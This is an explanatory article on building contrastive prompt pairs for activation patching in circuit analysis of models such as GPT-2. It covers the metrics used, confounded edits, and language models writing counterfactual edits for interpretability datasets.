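# Using language models to write contrastive prompt pairs for circuit analysis

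## Contrastive prompt pairs and why activation patching needs them

Circuit analysis is the branch of interpretability research that looks for the parts of a neural network that produce a particular behaviour. Researchers usually run a language model on a contrastive pair, two prompts that should differ in only one piece of information, so that the model's answer changes. They then search for the internal values that account for the change. The clean prompt is the one on which the model shows the behaviour under study. The corrupted prompt, also called the counterfactual prompt, changes it so that the behaviour disappears or the answer is different.

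People have mostly written these pairs by hand, one task at a time. More recently, researchers have started using language models and other software to write, align and choose them. To judge how well software does this, one has to know what a pair is for, which depends on activation patching, the procedure that uses it.

### The model and its parts

A language model reads text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. It computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit gives that token a higher probability of coming next. GPT-2 small, released by OpenAI in 2019 and used in much of the early circuit work, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP layer (a small feed-forward network). An attention head moves information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, while an MLP layer works on each position separately. Both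 add their output to the residual stream, a vector that the model keeps at each position, and the model computes its prediction from the vector at the last position. Each of these intermediate values is an activation.

A circuit is the subset of a model's components and connections that researchers think produces a behaviour. In the best-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examines how GPT-2 small continues the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. The paper traces this behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some detect that a name has occurred twice, others use that signal to reduce attention to the repeated name, and the Name Mover Heads copy the remaining name to the output.

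Their main measure was the logit difference, which is the model's score for the correct answer token minus its score for the alternative, here Mary minus John. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences of this kind. A difference of that size means the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

### Why a single prompt is not enough

In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda lists other things the model is probably doing on the same sentence, alongside the work of that circuit: recognising English, registering that this is the second clause, expecting a name, favouring names that have already appeared, and allowing for "John" being a more common word than "Mary". Ablating a head, for example by setting its output to zero, damages whatever it contributes to any of these. If performance drops, the researcher can't tell from the drop which job the head was doing.

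A second prompt supplies the missing control. If the two prompts share the language, the clause structure and the names, and differ only in the giver, the processing they have in common runs in much the same way on both and cancels out of the comparison. The choice of second prompt therefore determines which processing the experiment isolates. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Comparing it with "The Louvre is in" locates the components that handle the landmark and recall its city. If the second prompt is instead an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt, the comparison locates the components that register the language and may miss those that do factual recall.

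### Activation patching step by step

Take the Mary and John sentence as the clean prompt, with the answer "Mary". The corrupted prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", and its answer is "John". Activation patching replaces an internal activation in one run with its value from the run on the other prompt, and measures the change in output. In the version that Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe, it takes three runs:

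1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation, for instance the output of a single attention head, with the stored clean value. Everything downstream of that head then recomputes as usual.

The researcher repeats the third run for each component of interest and compares the results.

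Some invented figures show how the scoring works. Suppose the logit difference, always Mary minus John, is +3.2 on the clean prompt and −2.8 on the corrupted one. With one head patched, it rises from −2.8 to +0.8. The normalised recovery score is

recovery = (LD(patched) − LD(corrupted)) / (LD(clean) − LD(corrupted))

which here gives (0.8 + 2.8) / (3.2 + 2.8) = 3.6 / 6.0 = 0.6. A score of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means that it fully restored the clean behaviour. A negative score marks a component that pushes towards the wrong name, and Wang and colleagues found two heads of that sort.

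The recovery score can mislead when the corrupted answer mirrors the clean one, as it does in this pair. A patch that only damages the output, leaving both names equally likely, brings the logit difference to zero. With the invented figures, that counts as (0 + 2.8) / 6.0, or 47 per cent recovery, even though the patch carried no information about Mary. Nanda gives the same warning for the exactly symmetrical case, where the figure is 50 per cent. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest also looking at each name's score separately.

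They still prefer the logit difference to other metrics, partly because it cancels some unrelated effects. If a head raises the logits of every name in the sentence, it raises those of Mary and John alike, so its effect disappears in the subtraction. The probability of the right answer doesn't cancel such effects. It also cannot fall below zero, so once the corruption has pushed it close to zero, a harmful head can hardly lower it further. Zhang and Nanda found that one of the two heads working against the right answer went undetected for this reason.

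### Clean into corrupted, corrupted into clean

Activations from the corrupted prompt can also overwrite those of the clean run. This is called noising, and it tests whether an activation is necessary for the behaviour. Patching clean activations into the corrupted run, called denoising, tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron fires only when it receives both words. Corrupting the head in a clean run (noising) breaks the behaviour, so noising finds the head as well as the neuron. Restoring only the head in a corrupted run (denoising) has no effect because the neuron still doesn't receive "Peace", so denoising finds only the neuron.

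The advantage reverses when parts are redundant. If either of two heads can supply the answer, restoring one recovers the answer, but breaking one has no visible effect because the other still works. Something close to this happens in GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads that had been doing little took over the copying. In the invented example, a head with a recovery score of 0.6 might lower the clean logit difference only from 3.2 to 2.6 when patched in the other direction, a loss of 0.6 / 6.0 = 0.1. Both figures would be correct, but reporting only one would be misleading.

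### A faster approximation

Patching needs a separate run of the model for every activation tested, which becomes expensive in large models or at fine detail. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients. The gradient of the metric with respect to an activation gives the rate at which the metric changes as that activation changes a little, with everything else held fixed. Nanda multiplies this slope by the distance between the two runs:

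estimated effect = Σ (a(clean) − a(corrupted)) × ∂m/∂a

Here *m* is the metric, usually the logit difference. The gradient comes from the corrupted run, and the sum covers every number in the activation. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the head outputs two numbers, 1.5 and 0.2 in the clean run and 0.5 and 0.6 in the corrupted run, and that the gradients are 3.0 and −1.0. The estimate is (1.5 − 0.5) × 3.0 + (0.2 − 0.6) × (−1.0) = 3.4, close to the 3.6 from the real patch above.

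Two forward passes and one backward pass yield this estimate for every activation in the model. Nanda estimates that this reduces computation by a factor of about 30,000 for each head at each position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the same model. The estimate is linear, so it becomes less accurate as changes get larger. In his tests on the indirect-object task, it tracked real patching well for the outputs of individual heads but badly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer. He recommends it for finding candidates that more rigorous methods then check. The approximation is another reason to keep the two prompts close, since a larger edit will tend to move the activations further from where the gradient is accurate.

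### Faithfulness

Once patching has produced a list of components, researchers ask how much of the full model's behaviour remains when only the circuit works normally. This is faithfulness. O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, write it as

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where *m(M)* is the average metric for the full model and *m(C)* the average when every attention head outside the circuit carries its value from the corrupted prompt. For *m(∅)*, all the heads carry corrupted values. The corrupted prompts thus enter the calculation twice, as the filling for the rest of the model and as the zero of the scale.

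Wang and colleagues used a simpler measure, the gap in logit difference between the full model and the circuit. The gap was 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the performance. They replaced activations outside the circuit with averages over sentences containing three unrelated names. O'Neill and Bui tested the same 26 heads but used replacement activations from prompts in which the giver's name is swapped. They obtained a logit difference of 4.11, against 3.55 for the full model. This is 1.08 on their normalised scale, higher than the full model's score. Only Wang and colleagues averaged activations, so the difference between the two results cannot be attributed entirely to the prompt pairs. Even so, the comparison shows that a faithfulness score means little unless the corrupted prompts behind it are known.

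### What a good pair has to satisfy

The formulas above are demanding about the prompts that go into them, and most of the conditions can be read off directly.

An edit must change the answer because the recovery score divides by the gap between the clean and corrupted logit differences. If the answer stays the same and the two logit differences are 3.2 and 3.0, for example, a meaningless change of 0.1 counts as 50 per cent recovery. An edit is valid if it changes the answer as intended.

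**The model must answer the clean prompt correctly.** Otherwise there is no correct behaviour to restore, and the experiment measures movement towards a wrong answer. Zhang and Nanda drew 200 prompts for their arithmetic experiments and discarded those where the model's top answer was wrong.

**The two answers must begin with different tokens.** The logit difference compares one token with another, so it works for "Mary" and "John" but not for "New York" and "New Orleans". Both city names begin with the token "New", so the difference at that position is zero regardless of what the model has computed.

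The two prompts in a pair should differ only in the feature being studied. Patching finds whichever components handle the difference between the prompts, so if the pair is confounded by a second difference, a component that carries that second difference can score highly.

**Positions must correspond.** A patch copies the activation at, say, the tenth token of one prompt into the tenth token of the other. If a replacement name takes two tokens instead of one, every later token shifts, and the activation for "gave" is copied to the position of "a". Token matching prevents this by giving both prompts the same number of tokens, with corresponding words at the same positions.

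The fourth condition is harder to meet than it looks, because a one-word edit can change several things that the model tracks. In the Mary and John pair, replacing the giver's name changes both which name is the indirect object and whether it is the first or second name in the sentence. Wang and colleagues showed that GPT-2 small uses both facts. They built six sets of sentences that preserved, scrambled or reversed each kind of information, and patched activations from them into the heads that turn attention away from the repeated name. Reversing only the position information reduced the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, while reversing only the name information reduced it to 1.77. A researcher who used only the standard pair would measure the sum of the two effects and could easily attribute all of it to the name.

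Other edits to the same sentence separate these things. The variants below adapt a list by Heimersheim and Nanda to the running example, where the names appear in the order Mary, John, John.

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What changes | What patching then traces |
|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, Mary | The giver | Value and position of the indirect object |
| John, Mary, Mary | Both names, throughout | Value of the indirect object, with its position fixed |
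| Alice, Bob, Bob | The names, with the grammar intact | Where the model represents the names |
| Mary, John, Alice | The repetition | Features specific to the task, such as the fact that a name repeats |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | All the names and the repetition | All relevant components together |

Which row to use depends on the goal. For exploration, Heimersheim and Nanda advise narrow edits, which help identify what each component tracks. To confirm a finished circuit, they advise using a wide range of prompts that varies everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

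A set of pairs also needs to balance out any fixed bias the model has towards one answer. Nanda notes that such a bias in GPT-2 small favours "John" over "Mary" by about 1 logit, a third of the total difference in his example. Using each pair in both orders, so that every prompt serves once as clean and once as corrupted, cancels the bias.

### Why not just add noise?

Researchers can also produce a corrupted run without writing a second prompt. In a 2022 study of factual recall, Meng and colleagues did this by adding random Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which are the vectors that represent those tokens at the model's input. This was in effect an early attempt to automate the corrupted half of the pair, since noise can be applied to any sentence without a template or the need to align the tokens of two prompts. Researchers went back to replacing words because of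 the results this method produced.

Zhang and Nanda compared noise with word replacement on the same tasks. They set the noise, as in earlier work, to three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. For word replacement, they swapped the key tokens for similar ones of equal length. The methods often pointed to different components. On a task in which GPT-2 small completes a span of years, the two methods found mostly different heads, and those found by replacement matched earlier circuit studies much better. On factual recall, noise produced a peak in the middle MLP layers two to five times as high as replacement did. On addition and subtraction, replacement gave the sharper peak, so researchers can't correct for the choice of method by assuming that noise always exaggerates.

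Their explanation is that noise puts the model into a state that never occurred in training, and they checked this on the indirect-object circuit. On clean prompts, the Name Mover Heads gave the indirect object an average of 0.58 of their attention. When the researchers replaced the giver's name, the heads kept the same pattern with the roles of the names swapped. Under noise, the heads split their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the heads one step earlier in the circuit brought back the full logit difference after replacing the name (1.04 on the normalised scale), but only about half of it after noise (0.49). Noise had apparently both removed the information and damaged the mechanism that reads it.

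Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and do not claim that results obtained with noise are illusory. They recommend word replacement whenever possible, and noise only when the tokens do not align or no analogous word exists. This exception is a problem for anyone who hopes to study more complex tasks, where good pairs are hardest to write.

### Templates written by hand

The early circuit studies met these conditions by restricting the language of their prompts. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates with slots for two people, a place and an object. In one, two people go somewhere after lunch and one gives the other an object. They filled the slots from 100 English first names and a hand-made list of 20 common words, all one token long. They made the corrupted sentences from the same templates, using three unrelated names. This design ensured equal length, corresponding positions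 and single-token answers, so nobody had to check the pairs one by one.

Other tasks needed different corruptions. Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. Their corrupted prompts replace the last two digits of the first year with 01, so the model no longer has to avoid early years. O'Neill and Bui reused this set-up and describe the filters it needs. The noun must imply a duration. Years that the tokeniser treats as a single token, such as 1800, are excluded because the design needs the century and the last two digits in separate tokens. Start years ending in 01 or 99 are also excluded, so that every prompt has at least one right and one wrong completion. Neither the corruption nor these filters carry over to the indirect-object task or any other.

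When no template worked, researchers matched existing sentences. For factual recall, Zhang and Nanda assembled 145 pairs from two published datasets, choosing prompts with distinct answers and equal length under the GPT-2 tokeniser. If another model's tokeniser splits the words differently, researchers have to match the prompts again.

This approach was laborious, and its results were narrow. A circuit found on 15 templates has been shown only for those templates. Nanda observes that the indirect-object work never looked beyond simple sentences of this type, and that the same heads could be doing something quite different on other text. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that repeated the other name as well ("Mary had a good day"), the model preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent before. They could not fully explain the failure, because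 neither their clean nor their corrupted sentences contained that pattern.

Early work on automating circuit analysis did not automate writing the prompts. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes circuit research as three steps: choosing a behaviour with a dataset and a metric, deciding how finely to divide the model, and patching until only the necessary connections remain. The paper's algorithm, ACDC, automates the third step. On the years task, it reduced about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 Small to 68, all of which people had already found by hand. Conmy and colleagues report that the methods they tested were very sensitive to the choice of corrupted prompts, which ACDC takes as given.

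A year later, in 2024, O'Neill and Bui automated more of the work but still built their examples by hand. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that compresses activations into a few active features, on the outputs of GPT-2 small's attention heads. Ten examples were enough, half of them positive (the model can predict the next token) and half negative (similar text with no correct continuation). The circuit consisted of the heads whose features appeared only on the positive examples. The procedure took seconds where ACDC took hours, and it needed neither patching nor a metric to find the heads. O'Neill and Bui list as a limitation that they "must carefully craft negative examples", which have to be close in meaning to the positive ones yet corrupted enough to switch the circuit off. They hoped that a gradient-based method would one day select both kinds of example automatically.

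## How small and how accurate the edits written by language models are

Since at least 2023, text classification researchers have asked language models for something close to the negative examples that O'Neill and Bui had to write by hand. The model has to change a text just enough to change its label, for instance by turning a negative film review into a positive one with as few new words as possible. *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation* (2023), an early evaluation, covered four tasks and found the edits satisfactory in most cases. The models did worse on relation extraction, where the label is the relationship between two named things, because their edits ignored what kind of thing each name stood for.

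Most of these studies evaluate edits as explanations of a model's decision or as extra training data, not as inputs to activation patching. They are still useful here because patching also needs edits that change the answer and leave the rest of the text alone. They help little with token matching, because none of the usual measures requires the two texts to be the same length.

### Measuring validity and minimality

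The usual measure of an edit's validity is the label flip rate, which *iFlip* (2026), a method that refines edits over several rounds of feedback, writes as

LFR = (1/N) Σ 1[M(x) ≠ M(x′)]

where *x* is the original text, *x′* the edited one and *M* the model that labels them. The bracket counts 1 for each pair whose labels differ.

The formula doesn't specify which label must change. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Truth or Twist?* that an edit meant as an explanation must flip the model's prediction, while an edit meant as training data must flip the true label. An edit used for patching must do both, since the studied model has to answer the clean prompt correctly and then change its answer for the edited one.

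*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) includes an example alongside its prompts. The model reads "An animal is running outside" and has to judge whether it follows that a dog is chasing a ball across a grassy field. It wrongly answers yes. It then changes "An animal" to "A cat", and its answer becomes no. The edit counts as a success because the prediction flipped, but a patching experiment would have no correct behaviour to restore.

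Minimality is how little the edit changes beyond what is necessary. Most studies approximate it with a distance between the two texts. Kalyvas and colleagues use closeness, which is one minus the number of insertions, deletions and replacements divided by the length of the longer text. They illustrate their prompts with the review "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience". One edit gives "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising", and another gives "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and managed to engage the audience". Counting in words, the first makes seven changes to an 11-word sentence, so its closeness is 1 − 7/11 = 0.36, and it shortens the sentence to eight words. The second makes three changes, so its closeness is 0.73, and it keeps all 11 word positions.

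A second common measure is semantic similarity, the cosine of the angle between the vectors that a separate model computes for the two texts. Both measures show how much the text changed, but not how much it had to change. Measuring that would require finding the smallest edit that works, and nobody can search every possible English sentence.

### Asking for smaller edits

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this problem by using tasks that each have fewer than 2,000 possible inputs. In the income task, a model reads a person's age and level of education and predicts whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. With 80 ages and 24 levels of education, there are 1,920 possible inputs. The other two tasks, with four features each, were to predict whether a house costs more than $1.5 million and whether a patient has heart disease.

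The researchers put each case into a sentence and recorded the model's prediction for every case. They then asked the model to revise each case so that it would have predicted the opposite, and tested the revision in a fresh conversation. They used the recorded predictions to find the nearest case that flipped the prediction. Their measure of minimality, excess distance, is the distance from the original case to the model's revision minus the distance from the original case to that nearest case. They calculated distance as the change in each feature as a fraction of its range, averaged over the features.

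Suppose the model predicts a low income for someone aged 27 and would change its prediction at 35 with the same education. Ages run from 17 to 96, so the necessary distance is (8/79 + 0)/2 = 0.05. If the model proposes an age of 50, the distance of its edit is (23/79 + 0)/2 = 0.15, and the excess distance is about 0.1.

Mayne and colleagues tested seven models, including Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. On the income task, average validity was 97.14 per cent when the models were asked only for an edit that would flip the prediction, but 36.30 per cent when they were asked for the smallest such edit. Averaged over all three tasks, the models found the exact smallest edit in 2.89 per cent of cases with the first prompt and 14.9 per cent with the second.

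The edits in the first condition were valid largely because they were extreme. o3 flipped every prediction on all three tasks, but its excess distance was 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. When asked to make a house expensive, it chose the largest house in the dataset 46 per cent of the time, with the maximum number of floors, bathrooms and bedrooms. Under the second prompt, its excess distance fell to 0.02 or less, but only about 40 per cent of its edits were valid. Part of that improvement arises because the score covers only valid edits. A small edit succeeds mainly when the original case was already close to the point where the prediction changes, so these are the cases left in the average.

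Validity still dropped when the researchers tried 20 rewordings of the prompt and three other definitions of distance with Llama 3.3 70B on house prices. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain the drop either, because the reasoning models picked the closest of four candidates at least 98 per cent of the time yet did no better at the full task. In 30 reasoning traces from a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, the researchers found no explicit attempt to predict the model's own answer to the revised case. Telling the model to make that prediction raised validity only from 21.44 to 23.34 per cent.

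This is a serious problem for anyone who accepts the first edit a model writes. It matters less if software can run the studied model on each draft and discard the failures. *Macro* (2026), a method for training models to write better edits, samples several drafts, removes duplicates and ranks the rest. A draft scores higher for changing the label, for shifting the logits further towards the new label, and for keeping the edit small.

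Explanation studies usually leave out the second of those rewards, but patching depends on it. By Mayne and colleagues' definition, the best explanation only just changes the model's prediction. That leaves too small a gap between the clean and corrupted logit differences for a reliable recovery score. A small change of wording is desirable for both explanation and patching, but an edit that barely flips the prediction makes a poor contrastive pair. Discarding every failed edit could therefore leave a researcher with many prompts on which the model was already undecided.

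### Film reviews and ordinary sentences

Kalyvas and colleagues worked with two kinds of free text: film reviews, and pairs of sentences where the first may or may not imply the second. They tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Their study appeared in September 2026, but the models are from earlier generations, so the figures probably understate what current systems can do.

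Each model labelled a text, edited it to reverse the label and then labelled the result. Model size had the biggest effect on how often the edit changed the model's own prediction. The smallest Llama model flipped its prediction on 3 to 6 per cent of the film reviews, depending on the prompt, while the largest model in each family did so on 82 to 96 per cent of texts across both tasks. Each doubling in size was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points in this rate.

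All the study's prompts asked for minimal changes, so it has no unrestricted condition to compare with Mayne and colleagues' first prompt. The one relevant comparison involves its rationale-guided condition, in which the model first lists the words responsible for its decision and may then change only those. The results for the two largest models follow.

| Model and task | Flip rate, plain prompt | Flip rate, rationale-guided | Closeness, plain prompt | Closeness, rationale-guided |
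|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, film reviews | 82% | 89% | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 72B, film reviews | 94% | 83% | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Llama 70B, sentence pairs | 87% | 87% | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Qwen 72B, sentence pairs | 94% | 92% | 0.77 | 0.78 |

Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that the rationale-guided prompt makes edits smaller but less likely to flip the prediction. The claim about flipping is too strong if they mean compared with the plain prompt, since the flip rate was higher with the rationale-guided prompt in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The claim is better supported when the comparison is with a third prompt, which kept the original classification in the same conversation and gave the highest flip rate in 12 of the 20.

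Sorting the combinations by whether the edits shrank or grew does reveal a trade-off. The rationale-guided prompt produced smaller edits than the plain prompt in 15 combinations, and the flip rate fell in nine of them. In the other five combinations, the edits grew and the flip rate rose every time. Asking for smaller edits thus tends to lower validity in free text too, but the loss is far smaller than in Mayne and colleagues' experiments, and some models show no loss. One likely reason is that particular words clearly signal sentiment. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" changes a review's sentiment considerably, whereas nothing in a description of a house marks the point at which a model will call it expensive.

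The study also compared the edits with the words that human annotators had marked as justifying each label. For the two largest models, between 44 and 61 per cent of the edits changed those words. Although the annotators may have missed some relevant words, a large share of what these models changed was apparently not needed to change the label.

*How Do LLMs Generate Contrastive Sentiments?* (Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2026) provides some evidence on how a model balances changing a text against preserving it, using GPT-2's completion of "Positive: This movie is good. Negative: This movie is". Some attention heads carry "good" forward and make the model more likely to repeat it. Other heads, together with MLP layers, combine "good" with the label "Negative" to produce a word such as "bad". The two mechanisms compete, so part of the processing that preserves a text also hinders the intended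 change.

The researchers then amplified one head that reads the new label and had GPT-2 rewrite whole sentences from film reviews. The flip rate rose from under 50 to over 90 per cent, while the number of edited tokens changed by less than 10 per cent. In this model, at least, the edits became more valid without becoming much larger. Nguyen and colleagues caution that they based their analysis on very simple prompts. A count of edited tokens also would not measure a shift in tone.

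### When people and models disagree about the label

All the flip rates above come from a model's own judgement of the edited text. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues compared such judgements with those of 90 people. Five Qwen and Llama models edited news items, film-review sentences and sentence pairs, and 15 models judged whether each edit had changed the label. The people labelled 45 edited texts for each combination of editor, method and dataset.

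Judges that came from a different model family and had no extra training on the dataset agreed with people most often. Judges with extra training on it agreed less, even though they were generally the most accurate at classifying ordinary texts. Even the best judge's flip rate differed from the human flip rate by an average of 22.78 percentage points.

Whether the model overcounted or undercounted label changes, compared with people, depended on the task. For edits that Qwen2.5-7B wrote with one of the two prompting methods, people found a changed label in 62 per cent of the film-review sentences, while the model itself found one in about 86 per cent. On the sentence pairs, people found a changed label in every edit, and the model in only about 56 per cent. The paper describes its differences as the judge's rate minus the human rate, but this would put some judges above 100 per cent, so it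 must be the human rate minus the judge's. With only 45 texts, sampling error could account for differences of several percentage points, but not for gaps of 24 and 44.

The film reviews are the more worrying case for patching. Software that keeps every pair on which the studied model changes its answer would have kept many edits that, according to human readers, did not reverse the sentiment. In those pairs, something else in the edit may have changed the model's answer.

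### Confounded pairs

A confounded pair is one in which something besides the intended variable also changes and could explain the effect. Suppose a researcher wants to find the components that track sentiment and gives a language model this review:

"I hated this film. It dragged, and I left early."

The model returns:

"This is a richly observed work whose unhurried pace rewards the attentive viewer and whose final scene lingers long afterwards."

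The edit is valid, because it turns a hostile review into a favourable one. But the review has also doubled in length, from 10 words to 20, and changed from conversational to formal language and from first person to third. If the model under study has learned that formal reviews tend to be favourable, patching a component that tracks formality will move the model's answer towards "positive". The researcher could then mistake that component for one that tracks sentiment.

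"I loved this film. It sparkled, and I stayed late" is a better edit, with the same length, register and grammatical person. It is also smaller, and smaller edits generally leave less room for unintended changes. But a low distance score doesn't guarantee that there are none. For example, replacing every "I" with "we" alters few words but changes the grammatical person throughout.

### Why more pairs of the same kind do not help

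It is tempting to deal with this by generating thousands of pairs and averaging. Whether that works depends on whether the unwanted property changes at random or always in step with sentiment. Let the model's output be

m = a·s + b·n

where *s* is +1 for a favourable review and −1 for a hostile one, *n* is +1 for formal language and −1 for informal, and *a* and *b* are the unknown strengths of the two influences. The change in output across a pair is

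Δm = a·Δs + b·Δn

If every edit turns a hostile, informal review into a favourable, formal one, then Δs and Δn are both 2 in every pair, and Δm = 2(a + b). If the average Δm is 6, then a + b = 3. The model could be responding to sentiment alone (a = 3, b = 0) or mostly to formality (a = 1, b = 2), and both explanations fit the data perfectly.

| Review | s | n | Output if a = 3, b = 0 | Output if a = 1, b = 2 |
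|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile, informal | −1 | −1 | −3 | −3 |
| Favourable, formal | +1 | +1 | +3 | +3 |
| Favourable, informal | +1 | −1 | +3 | −1 |
| Hostile, formal | −1 | +1 | −3 | +1 |

The confounded pairs contain only the first two rows, where the two explanations agree. Statistical fitting cannot separate them either. Estimating *a* and *b* from N such pairs by least squares requires inverting a 2 × 2 matrix whose four entries are all 4N. Its determinant is 16N² − 16N² = 0, so it has no inverse for any N. Adding pairs only makes the estimate of *a* + *b* more precise.

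Pairs that differ in only one property solve the problem. Rewriting an informal, hostile review to be favourable but still informal gives Δm = 2a, and rewriting it to be formal but still hostile gives Δm = 2b. Wang, Variengien and colleagues took this approach with the Mary and John sentences by reversing the name information and the position information separately.

A few pairs that change only sentiment are better than none, but they help only a little. If 95 pairs out of 100 change both properties and five change only sentiment, the estimate of *a* depends entirely on those five. Splitting the 100 pairs evenly between the two kinds would make its standard error about 3.2 times smaller (the square root of 50/5).

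Averaging works if the unwanted change is as likely to go one way as the other, since Δn then averages to zero. Edits by a single language model are unlikely to meet this condition, because a model tends to repeat the same choices. o3 picked the same maximal house in nearly half of its attempts, and *Macro* has to remove duplicates because language models often return identical edits even with random sampling. Similarly, if a model tended to make favourable reviews longer or more formal, it would do so throughout the set.

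The equation also assumes that the two influences add up. If formality makes the model more sensitive to sentiment, the equation needs a third term, c·s·n. Switching the sentiment then changes the output by 2(a − c) for an informal review and by 2(a + c) for a formal one. The researcher would need all four kinds of review in the table to tell *a* and *c* apart.

*Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) checks for one kind of unwanted change in reviews that judge several things at once, such as a restaurant's food and service. An edit counts as valid only if it flips the sentiment towards the chosen aspect and leaves the sentiment towards every other aspect unchanged. This check would catch an edit that praises the service as well as the food, but not the change from "I" to the third person in the film review above, because it covers only the properties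 that someone has labelled.

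## Contrastive pairs for discourse relations

"Bob is hungry, so he goes to the canteen" links a situation to its result. Linguists call such links discourse relations, which include cause, contrast, sequence and exemplification. If "but" replaces "so", the sentence stops making sense, because a contrast needs a different second clause, such as "the canteen is closed". A template with slots for names can't supply that clause, which has to fit the first one.

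In *Discursive Circuits*, Miao and Kan (2025) had a language model write these clauses for 27,754 contrastive pairs. They used the pairs to look for circuits in GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer model in the same family as GPT-2 small.

### The completion task

Each pair starts from a passage that linguists have annotated. The passage has a first argument ("Bob is hungry"), a connective ("so") and a second argument that completes it ("he goes to the canteen"). Miao and Kan keep the first argument and replace the connective with a counterfactual one, such as "but", which signals a different relation. They then add a second completion that fits the new connective.

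The clean prompt gives GPT-2 two options for finishing the discourse, "he goes to the canteen" and "the canteen is closed", and ends with "Bob is hungry, so". The corrupted prompt gives the same options but ends with "Bob is hungry, but".

The edit is the change of connective, which comes from a fixed table of five counterfactual connectives for each relation, so the language model doesn't write it. The clause that the model writes appears as an option in both prompts and is the correct answer to the corrupted prompt.

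This arrangement controls the comparison tightly because the two prompts are identical up to the connective. GPT-2 computes the activations at each position from that position and earlier ones only, so the activations before the connective are also identical, and patching them changes nothing. With one-word connectives like "so" and "but", the runs differ only at the last position. In the edited film reviews, by contrast, the prompts differed in the rewritten text.

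The prompts in a pair match less closely when their connectives differ in length, as "so" and "in other words" do. Miao and Kan don't explain how they aligned such pairs. Their circuits consist of connections between components and don't distinguish token positions. The guide to the software they used, AutoCircuit's *2) Circuit Discovery*, requires prompts of equal length for circuits that do.

### From a newspaper sentence to a patching run

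One of the printed examples comes from the Penn Discourse Treebank (PDTB), a collection of annotated *Wall Street Journal* text. Its first argument is "Robert S. Ehrlich resigned as chairman, president and chief executive", and its second is "Mr. Ehrlich will continue as a director and a consultant". The annotated relation between them is concession, signalled by "however".

The table of connectives offers "so" as one replacement. Miao and Kan sent the first argument, the new connective and a definition of the new relation to GPT-4o-mini, a small, inexpensive OpenAI model. Their instructions asked for a completion that

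- was coherent with the first argument and expressed the new relation as obviously as possible;
- had about as many words as the original completion;
- did not repeat the connective, but used other signals, such as negation for a contrast or a specific event for a cause or result.

GPT-4o-mini returned "the company faced significant leadership challenges afterward". The prompt lists both completions as options. The clean version ends with "however" and the corrupted version with "so".

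Miao and Kan ran GPT-2 on both prompts in each pair and used attribution patching, the gradient-based approximation, to estimate how much patching each connection would move the corrupted run towards the original completion. They averaged the estimates over 32 pairs for each relation and ranked the connections by the size of the average.

Miao and Kan illustrate the scoring with Bob's sentence, using the difference between the probabilities of the two completions' first words, "he" and "the". The difference is +0.9 after "so" and −0.8 after "but". Patching part of the network raises the second figure to −0.7, a recovery of 0.1 / 1.7, or about 6 per cent. Scoring by first words would be unreliable in a corpus like this. In one printed pair about a bookshop, for example, the completions begin with "The" and "the".

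### The corpus and its checks

The other three sources use different text, and two of them use different schemes for classifying relations.

| Source | Kind of text | Relations | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDTB | Newspaper articles | 13 | 11,843 |
| GDTB | Mixed genres, PDTB's scheme | 12 | 5,253 |
| GUM-RST | Mixed genres, a second scheme | 17 | 6,805 |
| SDRT | Chat during a board game, a third scheme | 10 | 3,853 |

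Miao and Kan dropped relations with fewer than 20 instances and pairs whose two completions were too similar. One author then checked 40 random pairs, ten from each source, and found every machine-written completion valid. Even if all 40 judgements were right, the failure rate could still be about 7 per cent, or some 2,000 pairs in the whole corpus.

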